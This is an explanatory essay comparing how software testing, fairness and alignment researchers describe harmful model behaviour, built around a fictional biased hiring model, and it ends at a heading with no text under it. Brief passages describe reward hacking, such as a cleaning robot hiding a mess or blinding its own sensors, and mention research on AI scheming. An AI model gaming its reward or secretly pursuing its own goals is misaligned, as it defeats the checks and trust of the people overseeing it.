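# How software testing, machine-learning fairness and AI alignment research describe harmful model behaviour

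## Three research communities and the problem they share

Three research communities study how AI systems come to behave harmfully and what can be done about it. Software-testing researchers, who work within software engineering, look for faults in programs, including those that contain a learned model. Fairness researchers study discrimination, accountability and transparency in automated systems, and many of them meet at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The three groups often examine the same behaviour in the same models, but they publish in different places, use different terms and disagree about what has gone wrong.

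### A job application under two names

A fictional employer receives 300 applications for a job as a payroll clerk. A language model, a program that responds to text with text, is given each application with the job description and returns a score from 0 to 100. A recruiter then looks only at the twenty applications with the highest scores. Emily Baker's application scores 82 and makes this shortlist. Somebody copies it, changing only "Emily" to "Lakisha", and the copy scores 76, too low for the shortlist. The employer repeats the swap on several hundred other applications, and the versions with the second name score about six points lower on average.

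This kind of test is older than language models. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés they sent to employers in Boston and Chicago drew 50% more callbacks when they had White-sounding names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a similar test of fourteen language models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name, answering yes or no to a phone interview for each candidate. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, approved candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in the other direction. The fictional employer's model therefore behaves like an old one, and the direction of its bias doesn't show how current systems behave.

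The repetition in the example also matters, because language models do not always give the same answer twice. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) scored identical CVs seven times with two recent OpenAI models. Scores from the smaller one, GPT-6 Luna, varied with a standard deviation of about four points, and in an average run 30% of the candidates who belonged in the top five dropped out of it. Changes of name or stated ethnicity had no statistically significant effect on either model's scores, but with that much noise the test could easily miss a small effect. A single drop from 82 to 76 would prove very little. The choice of test also affects the results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports a preregistered replication across hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons between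 names remained significant after statistical correction, while asking for a rating instead of a ranking shifted results about as much as the demographic changes did.

### How a model learns, and how developers check it

A model consists of a calculation and a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine what the calculation returns. Training sets the weights. Developers choose an objective, a quantity that measures how good the outputs are, and an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples to improve it. Suppose the employer trains a model on its own old files. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th application, $y_i$ for what happened to it (1 for hired, 0 for rejected), $f_w$ for the model with weights $w$, and $\ell$ for a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the outcome. Training then looks for the weights that make

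$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

as small as possible. Nothing in this expression refers to being good at payroll. It favours an accurate prediction of whom the employer used to hire, and if the employer used to pass over applicants with certain names, weights that reproduce the habit will beat weights that do not. Something of the sort happened with a hiring tool that became notorious in 2018: it learned from historical data and became biased against women, as *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recounts.

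The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several stages of language model training. Pre-training comes first and takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. The model usually learns to predict the next fragment of text in a collection drawn largely from the internet. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to suit it to a task or change how it responds. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a reward, a number that grades the output. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. The reward can come from people's judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Sometimes a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task, which alignment researchers call reward hacking.

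A model could score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them, so developers test it on data kept out of training, called held-out data or the test set. A benchmark is a standard test, typically a fixed test set with a scoring rule, that developers use to compare their models. Moritz Hardt, in the essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statistical theory prescribed locking test sets away, but machine-learning researchers put them online and competed on them for years. This worked better than the theory suggested it would. Hardt reports that the ranking of models on one image collection largely carried over to others, although the accuracy figures did not. For language models, even the rankings are in doubt, because the models train on so much of the web that an evaluator cannot know whether the test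 questions were in the training data.

Held-out data also has a simpler limit, which is that it can contain the same prejudice as the training data. If the employer sets aside a tenth of its old hiring decisions as a test set, the biased model will still score well on them.

### Three readings of the same six points

Nobody can say whether 82 or 76 is the correct score for the application. Software testers constantly face this problem in programs that contain a learned model, and they handle it by comparing outputs with each other. A tester would state a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how an output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Here, the rule is that changing the first name must not change the score. The score did change, so the tester has found a fault without knowing the right answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness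 Testing*, a survey of 100 papers, call such a defect a "fairness bug", meaning that the system departs from the fairness conditions it has to meet. Those conditions depend on the definition of fairness that the developers have adopted. The tester runs the program to show where it fails to meet them, and research in this field typically produces a tool that does this automatically. *GenFair* (2025), for instance, describes a systematic way to generate tests for fairness faults in language models.

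Six points matter to a fairness scholar because the shortlist has only twenty places. Somebody else gets the interview, and if this happens to applicant after applicant, the model is moving jobs from one group of people to another, which fairness researchers call an allocational harm. They study the model as part of a sociotechnical system, which is a technology together with the people, institutions and rules around its use. Here that includes the recruiter, the employer and the law. The recruiter turns out to be a weak safeguard. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people given recommendations from a racially biased AI system picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, whereas people without recommendations picked across groups at equal rates. Fairness researchers typically produce audits, which examine a system's behaviour or development against a stated standard and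 are often done by outsiders. New York City prohibits automated hiring tools that have not had an independent, published bias audit. One academic audit, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), builds 210 résumés and runs them against 14 job descriptions to test first whether a language-model screener responds properly to qualifications, and then whether indirect signs of a candidate's demographic group change its decisions.

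An alignment researcher would look at the training. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and here the employer intended to find good payroll clerks. Training can fail to achieve this because the objective is a poor proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, such as the record of past hires. The glossary calls this goal misspecification. Training can also fail through goal misgeneralisation, where the model learns a goal that fits the training data but fails on new cases. Perhaps names happened to correlate with some real qualification in the old files, and the model learned to rely on the name. Either way, the system has learned the wrong objective, and the six points are a symptom. Alignment researchers worry more about what the same mechanism will do in more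 capable systems, on tasks whose results people cannot easily check. They typically produce training methods, and evaluations that measure whether a model has some unwanted tendency.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) draws a similar contrast between the last two outlooks. Safety researchers often diagnose a mis-specified objective, while ethics researchers see the output of a sociotechnical system that encodes and scales historical inequities. The two diagnoses are compatible. The record of past hires is a bad objective because of how the employer treated people over the years, so a researcher can start from the objective or from that history. The remedies differ more, since one researcher would change the training and another might want the applicants, or a regulator, to have a say in what counts as a good candidate.

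Methods from one outlook can also serve another. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied methods for studying the inside of a model to the hiring problem; Marks works at the AI company Anthropic. They began with test cases in which a simple instruction not to discriminate had kept bias low. Then they added details a real employer might include, such as a company name, a description of the company's culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black over White and female over male candidates, and the models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds for the biased decisions. Karvonen and Marks then identified the patterns in the model's intermediate calculations that separate one race or gender from another, and shifted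 them to a neutral midpoint while the model ran. The gap fell below 2.5% in every case. The bias that appeared with the added details also counts against the simpler tests, because it shows that a model can satisfy the tester's rule in a bare prompt and break it once the prompt resembles an actual vacancy.

### Labels that fit loosely

Bibliometric studies, which measure research fields through their publications, mostly use the categories "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Fairness research makes up much of AI ethics, and alignment research much of AI safety, but neither field closely matches its category. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) sorts 69,290 conference papers and counts misuse and help with making weapons as AI safety, along with alignment. Roytburg and Miller use "alignment" for the whole area and divide it into a safety track and an ethics track. *Measuring the Machine* (2026)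 points out that alignment is elsewhere treated as a third field, or as part of either of the other two. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the term ought to cover all research that aims to reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias. They find that in practice people often treat work on bias as marginal to AI safety or outside it.

Neither label, ethics or safety, covers software testing. Roytburg and Miller searched twelve conferences and Silva and Oduro ten, none of them a software-engineering conference, so their figures can show how far ethics is from safety but not how far either is from testing. Safety research does use the vocabulary of software engineering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides its chapter on developing trustworthy systems into specification and validation, design and implementation,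 and verification, which software engineers would recognise as the parts of a project.

One short paper can speak all these dialects. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked small language models which of two first names better fitted a sentence. They looked for bias by gender, age and race, presented such measurement as a contribution to "transparency in AI safety", and proposed metamorphic testing as a next step. (The order in which the two names appeared had a stronger effect on the answer than anything the names implied about a person.)

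Some researchers also work across these communities. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who wrote a study with Bálint Gyevnár on the ethics–safety split, has posts in philosophy and in software and societal systems at Carnegie Mellon University, and another at Google DeepMind. Among the 4,564 authors with two or more papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, 51% had used keywords from both the safety list and the ethics list. That figure surely overstates how many belong to both communities, since one keyword from the other list is enough to count, and only 9.5% of the papers used keywords from both. Still, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, have some reason to call the opposition between ethics and safety a false binary.

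### What the separation leaves to explain

The boundaries between the three communities are loose, but their separation may still matter because each can miss part of the problem. A tester who accepts the developers' definition of fairness has little reason to ask who ends up on the shortlist. A fairness audit can establish that the gap exists without explaining how it arose in training, and an alignment researcher who treats the gap as a symptom may never think about the applicants.

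Ideas also move between fields. The paired résumé went from labour economics into audits of language models, and from there into the experiments of Karvonen and Marks. Software testers use almost the same operation. *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) substitutes sensitive attributes as one of its changes to the input. When two fields use similar methods, one may have borrowed from the other, or both may have arrived at the idea independently.

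The hardest question is whether the separation did harm, because it may also have had benefits. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) warn in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that fields that do not read each other can "rediscover" each other's concepts and tools without citation or learning, but that a forced synthesis could dilute independent lines of inquiry worth keeping. Rediscovery by itself may waste only a few people's time. Delay would be more serious, and the publication record should show it where one field had published a method that another needed, but years passed before anybody applied it there.

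## How the three communities formed and where they publish

The three communities took their present form within about two years, all in response to the spread of machine learning. In 2016 a group of alignment researchers set out problems that people could study on ordinary machine-learning systems. Software-testing researchers published a first method for finding discrimination in learned programs in 2017, and fairness researchers held the first conference of their own in February 2018. Software testing already had conferences, referees and professorships, whereas fairness researchers had to create a venue and alignment researchers mostly worked without one.

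### Testing meets learned models

In computer science, a paper at a selective conference can count for as much as a journal article does in other subjects. Software-testing researchers send much of their best work to the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), the International Symposium on Software Testing and Analysis (ISSTA) and the Foundations of Software Engineering conference (FSE), which for years met jointly with a European conference as ESEC/FSE. Research at these venues usually dealt with programs whose rules a programmer had written. Around 2017, more researchers there began to ask how to test learned models, which have weights instead of written rules.

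Fairness was an early topic. At ESEC/FSE in 2017, Sainyam Galhotra, Yuriy Brun and Alexandra Meliou presented Themis, a tool that feeds random inputs to a program, changes sensitive attributes such as race or sex, and counts how often the output changes. Their paper won a Distinguished Paper Award. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 100 papers on fairness testing, call Themis the first fairness-testing approach from the software-engineering community. Of the surveyed papers, 89% appeared in 2019 or later. Software-engineering venues published 49% of them and artificial-intelligence venues 42%.

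*Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) used a broader scope. From 420 papers, it kept 164 that treated fairness as a property of software, including work on design, verification and training data. Of these, 152 dated from 2017 or later. The largest single venue was FAccT, with 9.8% of the papers, ahead of FSE with 7.9% and ICSE with 6.1%. Soremekun and colleagues deliberately searched the fairness conferences, so FAccT's share doesn't show that software testers were publishing there in large numbers. Some of the researchers whose papers were included may not have considered their work software engineering.

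In *Software Fairness* (2018), Brun and Meliou explain why they think fairness belongs to software engineering. They accept that a system can learn bias from biased data, but add that bias can also come from vague requirements, poor design, implementation bugs and components that interact in unintended ways. They therefore compare fairness to software quality, which software engineers already have methods to specify, test and verify. A hiring model that scores everybody fairly, for example, could still produce an unfair shortlist if another part of the program dropped applications whose names contained an accent.

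In the same year, Brun, Meliou and Brittany Johnson organised FairWare (2018), a workshop on software fairness that invited policy makers as well as academics and practitioners. It met in Gothenburg on 29 May 2018, alongside ICSE, according to the bibliographic database dblp. The proceedings, also listed in dblp, begin with a guide to the competing definitions of fairness and include a paper on building social values into software design patterns. The keynote speakers were Aws Albarghouthi, Ricardo Silva and Julia Stoyanovich, according to the organisers' slides (Brun, Meliou and Johnson 2018, in *FairWare 2018*). All three speakers and Brun are on ACM FAccT's lists of the fairness conference's 2019 committees, so a few people were active in both communities almost from the start.

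The workshop did not meet again until 2022, under a new name, Equitable Data & Technology. The call for FairWare (2023) described many fairness issues as "often sociological in nature" and welcomed commentaries from outside computer science. That year's programme opened with a keynote by Os Keyes, "Fairness through Unfairness", followed by a presentation of a method for making image classifiers fair (ICSE, 2023).

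### A conference for fairness

Fairness researchers had met for several years at workshops held alongside other conferences, especially the workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML). Similar workshops dealt with recommender systems and language processing. The organisers brought these workshops together in a conference at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. In their announcement of FAT* (2018), they promised over 450 attendees, 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials. The keynote speakers were Latanya Sweeney, who directed a data-privacy laboratory, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor.

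The organisers gave one prize to a technical paper that quantified the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They gave another, for technical work "with an interdisciplinary lens", to a case study of a tool that predicts risk for a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Funding came from the MacArthur Foundation and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, as well as from Google, Facebook Research and the software company H2O.ai.

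In 2019 the conference met in Atlanta as ACM FAT*, having joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main learned society in computing. Its committee page lists eight tracks, including theory and privacy, measurement and audits, and law, policy and critical analysis. The organisers changed the name to FAccT immediately after the 2020 meeting in Barcelona.

In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) read and classified 224 publications from the 2018 to 2021 FAccT meetings, each of which could count under several topics. Fairness came up in 69% of them, transparency and accountability in 26% each, and long-term impact in 17%. The most common subject under "long-term impact" was trust and disinformation, which is quite different from what an alignment researcher would expect under that heading. Laufer and colleagues labelled 61.3% of the papers as science and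 engineering, 29.7% as humanities, social science or arts, and 9.9% as law. Machine learning dominated, although the conference defines its subject as sociotechnical systems in general. Legal, ethical and social-science work grew over the four years.

The papers on fairness mostly compared outcomes between social groups. Few examined whether a procedure was fair, whatever its outcome. Work on accountability tended to propose auditing tools or industry standards, and contained little on regulation or its enforcement. Data came from a narrow range of sources. Of the 75 papers that used an existing dataset, 18.7% used Adult Income, 17.3% used COMPAS (a set of criminal-justice records), and 10.7% used German Credit. Only 23 of the 224 publications collected original data.

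To study values, Laufer and colleagues counted words from a psychologists' dictionary of five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Words for fairness or its absence made up 53.5% of the 48,473 matches, and words for care or harm another 16.7%. Words for loyalty and authority were also fairly common, but mainly because papers about discrimination contain words like "group", "order" and "protect". The count is crude, but it agrees with the reading of the papers.

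They also wrote to 918 people connected with the conference, of whom 60 replied. Because so few replied, the survey is better evidence that a complaint existed than that most people shared it. Respondents gave the conference 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to other disciplines, but only 3.11 for the effect of reviewers' mixed backgrounds on the quality of peer review. Some described contempt for engineers, and others described a habit of improving technologies without asking whether they should be built. None of the 54 who described their politics chose conservative or libertarian. Respondents' suggestions for values the conference should take up next included safety.

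### Alignment without a conference of its own

Alignment research began well outside the university departments that study machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and wrote about machines that might improve themselves beyond human control. In 2003, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised a thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought such arguments to a much wider public. Most academics still regarded the subject as "very fringe", according to the AI professor David Krueger in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer.

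In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues tried to make AI safety respectable to people who trained models professionally. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and said that researchers could discuss these productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot.

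A cleaning robot might cause a negative side effect by knocking over a vase because that is quicker than going around it. It might engage in reward hacking by covering up a mess instead of cleaning it, or by switching off its vision so that it sees no mess. In both cases the designers have given it the wrong objective. Scalable oversight deals with objectives that are impractical to check often. For example, the robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and it cannot ask the owner about every object. The other two problems concern learning. Safe exploration means trying different mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift means coping with conditions unlike those in training, such as when a robot that learned in an office goes to work in a factory.

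For each problem, Amodei and colleagues suggested approaches and experiments, and showed where the obvious approach fails. To prevent side effects, a designer could penalise a robot by $d(s_i, s_0)$, the distance between the room's present state, $s_i$, and its initial state, $s_0$. The robot would then also resist changes that people made to the room. A better penalty compares the room with the state it would have reached under a passive policy, $\pi_{\text{null}}$, in which the robot stands still. But suddenly doing nothing may itself have a large effect if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

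"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" overlapped with both fairness research and software testing. It listed fairness among the related problems, with a single question about how to make sure that machine-learning systems do not discriminate, and cited a work on hiring by algorithm. Amodei and colleagues expected "fruitful intersection" between such topics and their own. In the part on distributional shift, they also borrowed the idea of a contract from software design, which states what a component guarantees and under what conditions. They observed that most learned systems have a very brittle contract, because they are guaranteed to work well only if the data in use has the same distribution as the training data. The paper listed MIRI separately, under the heading "Futurist Community", as a group working at "a more philosophical level".

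The paper gave alignment researchers an agenda, but they had no annual meeting of their own. Some submitted work to the big machine-learning conferences. Many others posted preprints, which are papers made public before or without peer review, or wrote for LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people interested in rationality, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Donors, nonprofit organisations and AI companies paid for much of the work.

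Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang studied this arrangement at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, which grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) and concern about threats to humanity's survival. They examined how the group forms and passes on its ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions, all of which reinforce each other. For example, a student might join a reading group, find the forums, take career advice and go to work at an AI company, while still reading and discussing research on the forums. Members also take jobs in universities and policy organisations, so their ideas keep reaching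 people who have never visited a forum. The study does not compare this community with fairness researchers, who also have recruitment routes and shared convictions.

Ahmed and colleagues published the study in a journal special issue. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists constrain what people can say in mainstream computer-science publications.

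### Speed, access and outside review

The main argument for working outside the universities is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years is reluctant to wait that long. Peer review in machine learning is also poor, with overworked referees using chatbots to review papers. A forum post can get detailed comments much sooner.

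Access to models also affects where researchers work. AI companies keep their strongest models closed, and no university department can afford to train a comparable one. Many researchers conclude they must join a company to study the systems they worry about, though some employees say they have little more access than academics. Nonprofits such as Apollo and Redwood Research are a third option, with more resources than a university and fewer commercial constraints than a company.

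The drawback is that the people who check the work often know those who did it. Funders, nonprofit staff and company researchers live in the same few cities, and often in the same houses. When Krueger asked alignment researchers outside academia why they did not publish at machine-learning conferences, they said that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Transformer also cites a critique of research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. The critique treats the risk as serious, but compares the field with the ape-language research of the 1970s, when scientists who hoped to find language in chimpanzees read too much into what the animals did. It also points out that a small, overlapping set of people writes most of the scheming papers.

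Company review is no substitute for peer review. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read drafts mainly for how they would look. Another former researcher said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than discussion of its downsides. This kind of review is a more serious problem than slow or friendly referees, because outsiders cannot criticise a result that is never published. The accounts in Transformer's article come from only a few people, one of them anonymous. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in the field the article criticises, though that connection should, if anything, have made the article gentler.

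### What each community rewards

Each community's vocabulary fits the work that its referees, funders and employers reward. These incentives are probably only part of the explanation, since people also choose a field because they already think in its terms.

A software-engineering paper typically needs to present a technique that finds more faults than an earlier one, or finds them faster. The term "fairness bug" suits that purpose well because researchers can count bugs. Soremekun and colleagues found 20 papers in their collection on testing for unfairness, four on working out what the fairness requirements should be, and only two on auditing, although audits are common in fairness research. Chen and colleagues knew of no fairness testing of the parts of a system outside the learned model, such as the user interface or data storage, although Brun and Meliou had argued that bias could start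 there. A model is easier to test on its own, and doing so allows a clean comparison with the previous tool.

Funding could also push researchers towards different terms. The slides for the talk *Engineering Software to Prevent Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (Brun, 2021) acknowledged grants from the US National Science Foundation and support from Oracle Labs. They also listed two websites for the group's work, one with "fairness" in its address and the other with "aisafety", so the same researchers could evidently present themselves under either term.

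At FAccT, a paper may have to satisfy both a statistician and a lawyer. Broad words such as "accountability" help because each can interpret them in their own way, but one respondent in the survey by Laufer and colleagues complained that the field had never settled what it meant by "AI" or "algorithm". Several wanted separate reviewing pools for each discipline, while another objected that this would only recreate the old divisions between disciplines. Respondents also worried about company money. One wrote that some questions "are difficult to ask within industrial research", and another asked for stricter disclosure of funding. Respondents also feared that associating with the conference could harm junior researchers' careers, and that a separate venue might isolate people who cared about values from the rest of computer science.

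Alignment researchers took much of their early technical vocabulary, such as reward, exploration and oversight, from reinforcement learning. Amodei and colleagues had good reason to use these terms, since they wanted machine-learning researchers to run the experiments. The forums added other terms, and no referees required authors to check whether another field already had a word for the same thing. To join the Alignment Forum, researchers must win the trust of existing members, typically by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. Doing alignment research for a living is not enough, so ambitious newcomers have a strong reason to learn the local vocabulary. Applicants for funding have a similar incentive. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gave more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI" in roughly the two years after January 2024, according to Transformer.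 Researchers who apply for some of that money will naturally describe their projects in terms of transformative AI.

The word "safety" has become valuable to companies. In a study of corporate narratives, De (2026) argues that safety becomes a strategic discourse when the organisations with the most resources can steer how the public and regulators understand it. Fairness researchers had similarly warned that companies used narrow definitions of fairness to excuse what they were already doing.

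### The pause letter

The differences became a public quarrel in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose grants had helped to fund *Concrete Problems* co-author Paul Christiano, published an open letter in which it asked all AI laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months and warned of "potentially catastrophic effects on society".

Some of the sharpest criticism of the letter came from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had spent years working on the harms of AI. The letter had cited their work on the dangers of large language models, and they published a reply within days. Gebru had sat on the executive committee of the fairness conference in 2019, and Mitchell had chaired one of its tracks. According to Bristow and colleagues, the four objected that the letter gave too much attention to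 speculative risks and disregarded harms that the industry was already causing.

The division is older than the quarrel. In the full version of their paper, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) trace the tension back several years and say that press coverage, open letters and social media made it more visible. Those media also shaped how people saw it. For example, someone who agreed with only half of an open letter could not show that by signing it. A reader who first learned of the two communities from that week's news would have seen two camps, one worried about the future and the other about the present, and nothing about the people who worked on both. The coverage hardly mentioned software-testing researchers.

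Bristow and colleagues worry that such a picture can come true. Once people sort themselves into camps, each side stereotypes the other more easily, and people who partly agree with their opponents keep quiet because they think they are alone. Bristow and colleagues recommend that people say openly when the other side is right, and that institutions assign different concerns to different teams instead of making everyone agree on priorities. They also suggest testing disputed claims empirically where possible. Testing may settle claims about what a model does, but it won't decide how much weight to give present harms relative to future ones.

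### Venues that want both

Their paper appeared at a conference that already mixed the two groups, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). AIES first met in 2018, the same month as FAT*, and accepts work on both long-term risk and discrimination. A newer organisation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), combines the two explicitly. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before governments gathered there for the AI Action Summit. The association's president was Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, one of the first university centres for alignment research, in 2016.

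A meeting like this gives authors a reason to write for readers who do not share their terms. It cannot by itself change what software engineering hiring committees give credit for or what donors will fund. The association's name covers only two of the three communities. The closest equivalent that software testers had created was FairWare, a one-day workshop held alongside their main conference.

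## What each community means by harm and by safety

Researchers at the same conference can mean different things when they call a system safe. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a "boundary object", a sociological term for a concept loose enough for several groups to use together without agreeing on a definition. Wang compares two American policy texts. In the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), safety meant preventing unintended harm in ordinary use, including discrimination. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, was mainly about incidents that kill many people or cause huge financial damage, so a model could satisfy either text and violate the other.

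### Where the failure lies

Suppose the employer of the payroll clerks now wants a model that predicts which applicants will stay for at least two years, because training new clerks is expensive. The model predicts this well, and changing an applicant's first name no longer changes the score. However, it takes about eight points off any application with a gap of more than a year in the work history, because people with such gaps left sooner in the employer's past records. Many people with such gaps had stopped work to look after children or because they were ill, and hardly any now reach the shortlist.

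A software tester needs a specification before calling the hiring model's behaviour a failure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the usual vocabulary, which comes from an international standard. An error is a mistaken human action or a wrong state of the system, and a fault is the form the error takes in the software. A failure occurs when the system cannot perform a required function or stay within specified limits. If a programmer mistypes an age limit, the faulty line may go unnoticed for years until someone of that age applies. The hiring model has no such line, and it passes testing unless somebody has written a requirement about career breaks.

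A fairness researcher would start with the people who lost interviews. Their loss, like the one in the names example, is an allocational (or allocative) harm, in which a system withholds an opportunity or resource from some groups more than others. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out. If the model also wrote summaries for the recruiter and described applicants with career breaks as "less committed", that would be a representational harm even if they got the interview. An auditor can measure the allocational harm by comparing interview rates, but a stereotype may not affect any decision that the auditor could count. Fairness researchers also look for causes outside the model, such as the employer's decision to value length of stay or a shortage of childcare. The employer might then address the harm by offering part-time hours, without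 changing the software.

For an alignment researcher, the failure is a gap between the objective the system pursues and the one people intended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a passage that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, warned that a system whose assigned objectives "don't fully capture our real objectives" will probably have incentives that conflict catastrophically with what people want. If the employer wanted only clerks who stay, the hiring model is doing what it should. If the employer also wanted to treat parents decently but never put that into the objective, the model is misaligned. Some definitions refer to human values in general, so the researcher has to decide whose values count.

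### A system that works as intended and is still hazardous

Safety engineers, who work on systems such as aircraft, railways and power stations, define a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm to people, property or the environment, and risk as the probability of that harm combined with its severity. Khlaaf gives the example of a language model whose biased output harms some groups disproportionately. She rates the severity of this hazard as "critical" and its likelihood as "occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten. The career-break rule would also count as a hazard, whatever the employer had specified or intended.

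Khlaaf uses this vocabulary to argue that AI researchers are wrong to call alignment "safety". The security company Trail of Bits first published her paper in March 2023. She had systems such as GPT-3 and Bard in mind, but the paper reached a preprint server only in June 2026, so it can look like a comment on much newer ones.

Khlaaf starts from the engineering term "system requirement", a statement of what a system must do to satisfy somebody's intent or needs. Human values are needs of this kind, so acting in line with them is a system requirement for an AI system. Safety concerns what the system does to its surroundings, including when it meets its requirements. In her example, a system requirement for a driverless car is that it move into the correct lane for an approaching turn. A safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling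 at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car that cuts in front of a lorry to reach its lane meets the system requirement but violates the safety requirement. Khlaaf concludes that developers who equate safety with meeting intent can "abdicate safety", and that alignment should not count as part of safety.

Alignment researchers can answer the example of the car with the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which also meets its stated objective when it knocks over a vase. The paper blames the objective for leaving out something the designers wanted. Alignment in this sense therefore covers many harms that a system causes while meeting its written specification, but not harms that the people in charge intend or do not mind. An employer, for example, may know what the model does to parents and keep it anyway. Khlaaf's practical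 point still holds despite this objection, because even well-meaning developers need to search for hazards in complex systems, which cause harms that nobody thought to rule out.

Khlaaf's alternative also has difficulties. She accepts that nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability that a learned model will fail, because its design specifies the learning process but not what the model learns from it. Safety engineers also assess a system for a particular use. Aviation authorities, for example, certify specific aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf therefore wants developers to assess a general-purpose model separately for each application. That is feasible for a hiring tool, but much harder for a model that people will use in ways its developers never considered.

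An international guide to safety standards defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, discuss Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought experts in a democracy should calculate risks and leave society to decide which to accept.

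Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI-safety organisations of both estimating risk and deciding how much is acceptable, while redefining the engineers' terms. They call this "safety revisionism". Their main concern is military AI, where officials might approve a system because terms such as "safety case" imply that it meets established standards. As evidence, they cite frameworks in which companies promise to avoid a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining one or giving a numerical limit. This is good evidence that the thresholds are missing, but it doesn't show that officials have approved a dangerous system because of the terminology. In the hiring example, an engineer could estimate how many parents the model will exclude but has no special authority to say how many are acceptable, and fairness researchers would say that the employer has none either.

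### Should all work on AI harms count as AI safety?

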